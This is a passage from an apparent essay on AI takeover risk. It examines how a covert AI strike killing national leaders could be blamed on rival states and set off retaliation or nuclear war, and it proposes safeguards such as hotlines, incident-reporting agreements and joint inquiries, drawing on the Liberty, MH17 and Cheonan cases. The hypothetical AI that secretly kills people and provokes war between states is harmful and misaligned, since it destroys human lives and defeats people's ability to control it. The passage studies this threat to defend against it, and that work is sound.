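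Public anger, like fear, pushes leaders toward retaliation, even if they don't expect another attack. In the Russia game, a player worried about asking freezing Americans to accept a response they would never see. A new president whom few people voted for might feel this pressure more than an established one, and might see a show of force as the quickest way to win the army's loyalty.

The same weakness can also deter a successor from going to war. A general who has just taken power needs reliable troops near the capital and cannot easily spare them for a foreign war. Jones and Olken found that killing an autocrat raised the probability of a move to democracy by 13 percentage points compared with a failed attempt, whereas killing a democratic leader made no difference to the country's institutions. Autocratic successors would therefore have more reason than democratic ones to worry about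 losing power at home. Insecure leaders have both started wars and avoided them, and nobody could say in advance what the new leaders in a dozen capitals would do.

Leaders who want to avoid a war can use doubt about who was responsible to say that the investigation must continue. If neither government makes its suspicions public, neither has to answer to its own hawks. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil installations. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement aligned with Iran, claimed the attack, and Iran denied involvement. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, but neither bombed it. Sukin and Hedgecock mention video evidence against Iran, so the denial can't have convinced many officials, but it may still have helped a Saudi government that did not want to fight. The murder of a king would have been harder to overlook than damage to a refinery, and leaders can no longer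 plead doubt once a minister has accused the rival on television.

### Nuclear scenarios without politics

Misdirected retaliation could remain a limited exchange. The decapitation argument does not require further escalation, because states that are bombing each other are unlikely to cooperate against an AI. The likelihood of nuclear war is much harder to judge. According to an assessment of the war in Ukraine published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nobody can estimate the likelihood of nuclear escalation. The only wartime uses of nuclear weapons, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, were deliberate. No conventional war has turned nuclear through miscalculation, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

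This is a fair warning against precise figures, but the absence of cases is still evidence against very high ones. If each serious crisis between nuclear powers had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through thirty such crises without a nuclear war would be about 4%. The record puts a much looser limit on how dangerous a worldwide decapitation strike would be, because it would not be an ordinary crisis.

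Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, argues that nuclear weapons are used often in planners' scenarios, but never in practice since 1945, because the scenarios leave out politics. Somebody has to decide to cross the nuclear threshold despite all the reasons that have stopped every leader for eight decades, and a scenario that takes this decision for granted leaves out the hardest part. Many strategists have thought catalytic war unworkable, and the same criticism applies to it, since either government could stop the process by waiting.

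Step 4 of the decapitation argument, "suspicion leads to retaliation", is open to this objection because it can combine many separate political choices into one step. A successor would have to choose a target, persuade ministers and commanders who had doubts, and accept the likely destruction of his or her own cities over a murder that the target might not have committed. A defender of the argument can answer that the strike removes the people who have exercised this restraint. That only partly meets the objection, because their successors would face the same threat of destruction.

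Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, is less confident that politics would hold leaders back. He argues from extensive survey research that the public is willing to support nuclear use under many conditions, and that governments need stronger checks on the decision. His evidence is compatible with Michaels's argument, because leaders may have avoided nuclear weapons mainly for fear of retaliation or defeat, while voters, who would not have to give the order, were more permissive. If so, public opinion could not be relied on to restrain a successor who wanted to use them, and the outcome would depend heavily on the character of a few people nobody had chosen for the task.

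### Hotlines and agreements

The simplest protection against a wrong accusation is a quick way to talk to the accused. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. On 8 June, aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of its crew. At first American officials did not know who was responsible, and some suspected the Soviet Union. Israel then admitted that its forces had attacked the ship, and said they had done so by mistake. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the *Liberty*, so that Moscow would not misread the flights.

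The Americans used the hotline to explain their movements, which the Soviets could check against what their own ships and radars detected. The hotline would be less useful for denying a murder, because the other side would have nothing to check the denial against. But even a denial the accuser doesn't believe gives it something to weigh before acting, and if both new leaders mention their own dead during a call, that might be how each first learns that the killings extend beyond their own country.

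In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning system, or signs of interference with that system, if these could create such a risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions.

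The drafters understood that an event neither side had caused might frighten both, and a silent AI would create just this situation. But the agreement covers nuclear incidents, so neither government would have to tell the other that its president had been poisoned or shot unless the attack also disturbed the warning systems. The agreement also binds only two states. A similar promise to report the sudden death or disappearance of a national leader, with China and other nuclear powers included, would be a modest addition on paper. Governments might resist it because they would have to announce their own weakness at the worst possible time.

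Communication links between Washington and Beijing have a poor record when relations are bad. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The planned channel for AI incidents would also be of limited use in this scenario, because officials would think to use it only if they suspected an AI, and on the first day they might suspect the other country instead. The two governments would do better with a single line for any unexplained attack, staffed by people who stay in post when leaders die and who can prove their identities to each other.

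### Joint investigations

A joint international inquiry can protect an accused state from a hasty verdict and the accuser's leaders from demands to act before it ends. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint investigation team. In September 2016 the team concluded that the missile launcher had come from Russia, and in May 2018 it named the Russian brigade that owned the launcher. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence.

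The Netherlands pursued Russia through sanctions and courts and did not use force. The investigation was at most part of the reason. A small country was never likely to attack Russia, and governments that do not want to fight have good reason to choose a long inquiry, as Johnson did after Kennedy's murder. But the inquiry probably made restraint easier to defend, because ministers could point to steady progress towards a trial.

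Russia rejected the findings of the international team that investigated the downing of Flight MH17. It was not a member of the team, vetoed a proposal for a UN tribunal in 2015 and still denies responsibility. North Korea also denied blame after an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010 and killed 46 sailors. A South Korean team with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden concluded in less than two months that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. North Korea rejected this finding and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea did not admit them. South Korea cut off most trade with the North but did not attack it.

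An inquiry into a worldwide decapitation strike would have to include the suspects, because every major suspect would also be a victim and would hold bodies, devices and network records that the others needed. Suspects are normally kept out, since a guilty state could tamper with the evidence or learn how much the investigators know. American and Chinese pathologists would have to examine each other's dead while each government still half believed the other was responsible. The *Cheonan* investigation took eight weeks even with a single wreck and experts from friendly countries, so the new leaders would have to agree to stand their forces down, or at least hold them in place, long before they could learn who was responsible.
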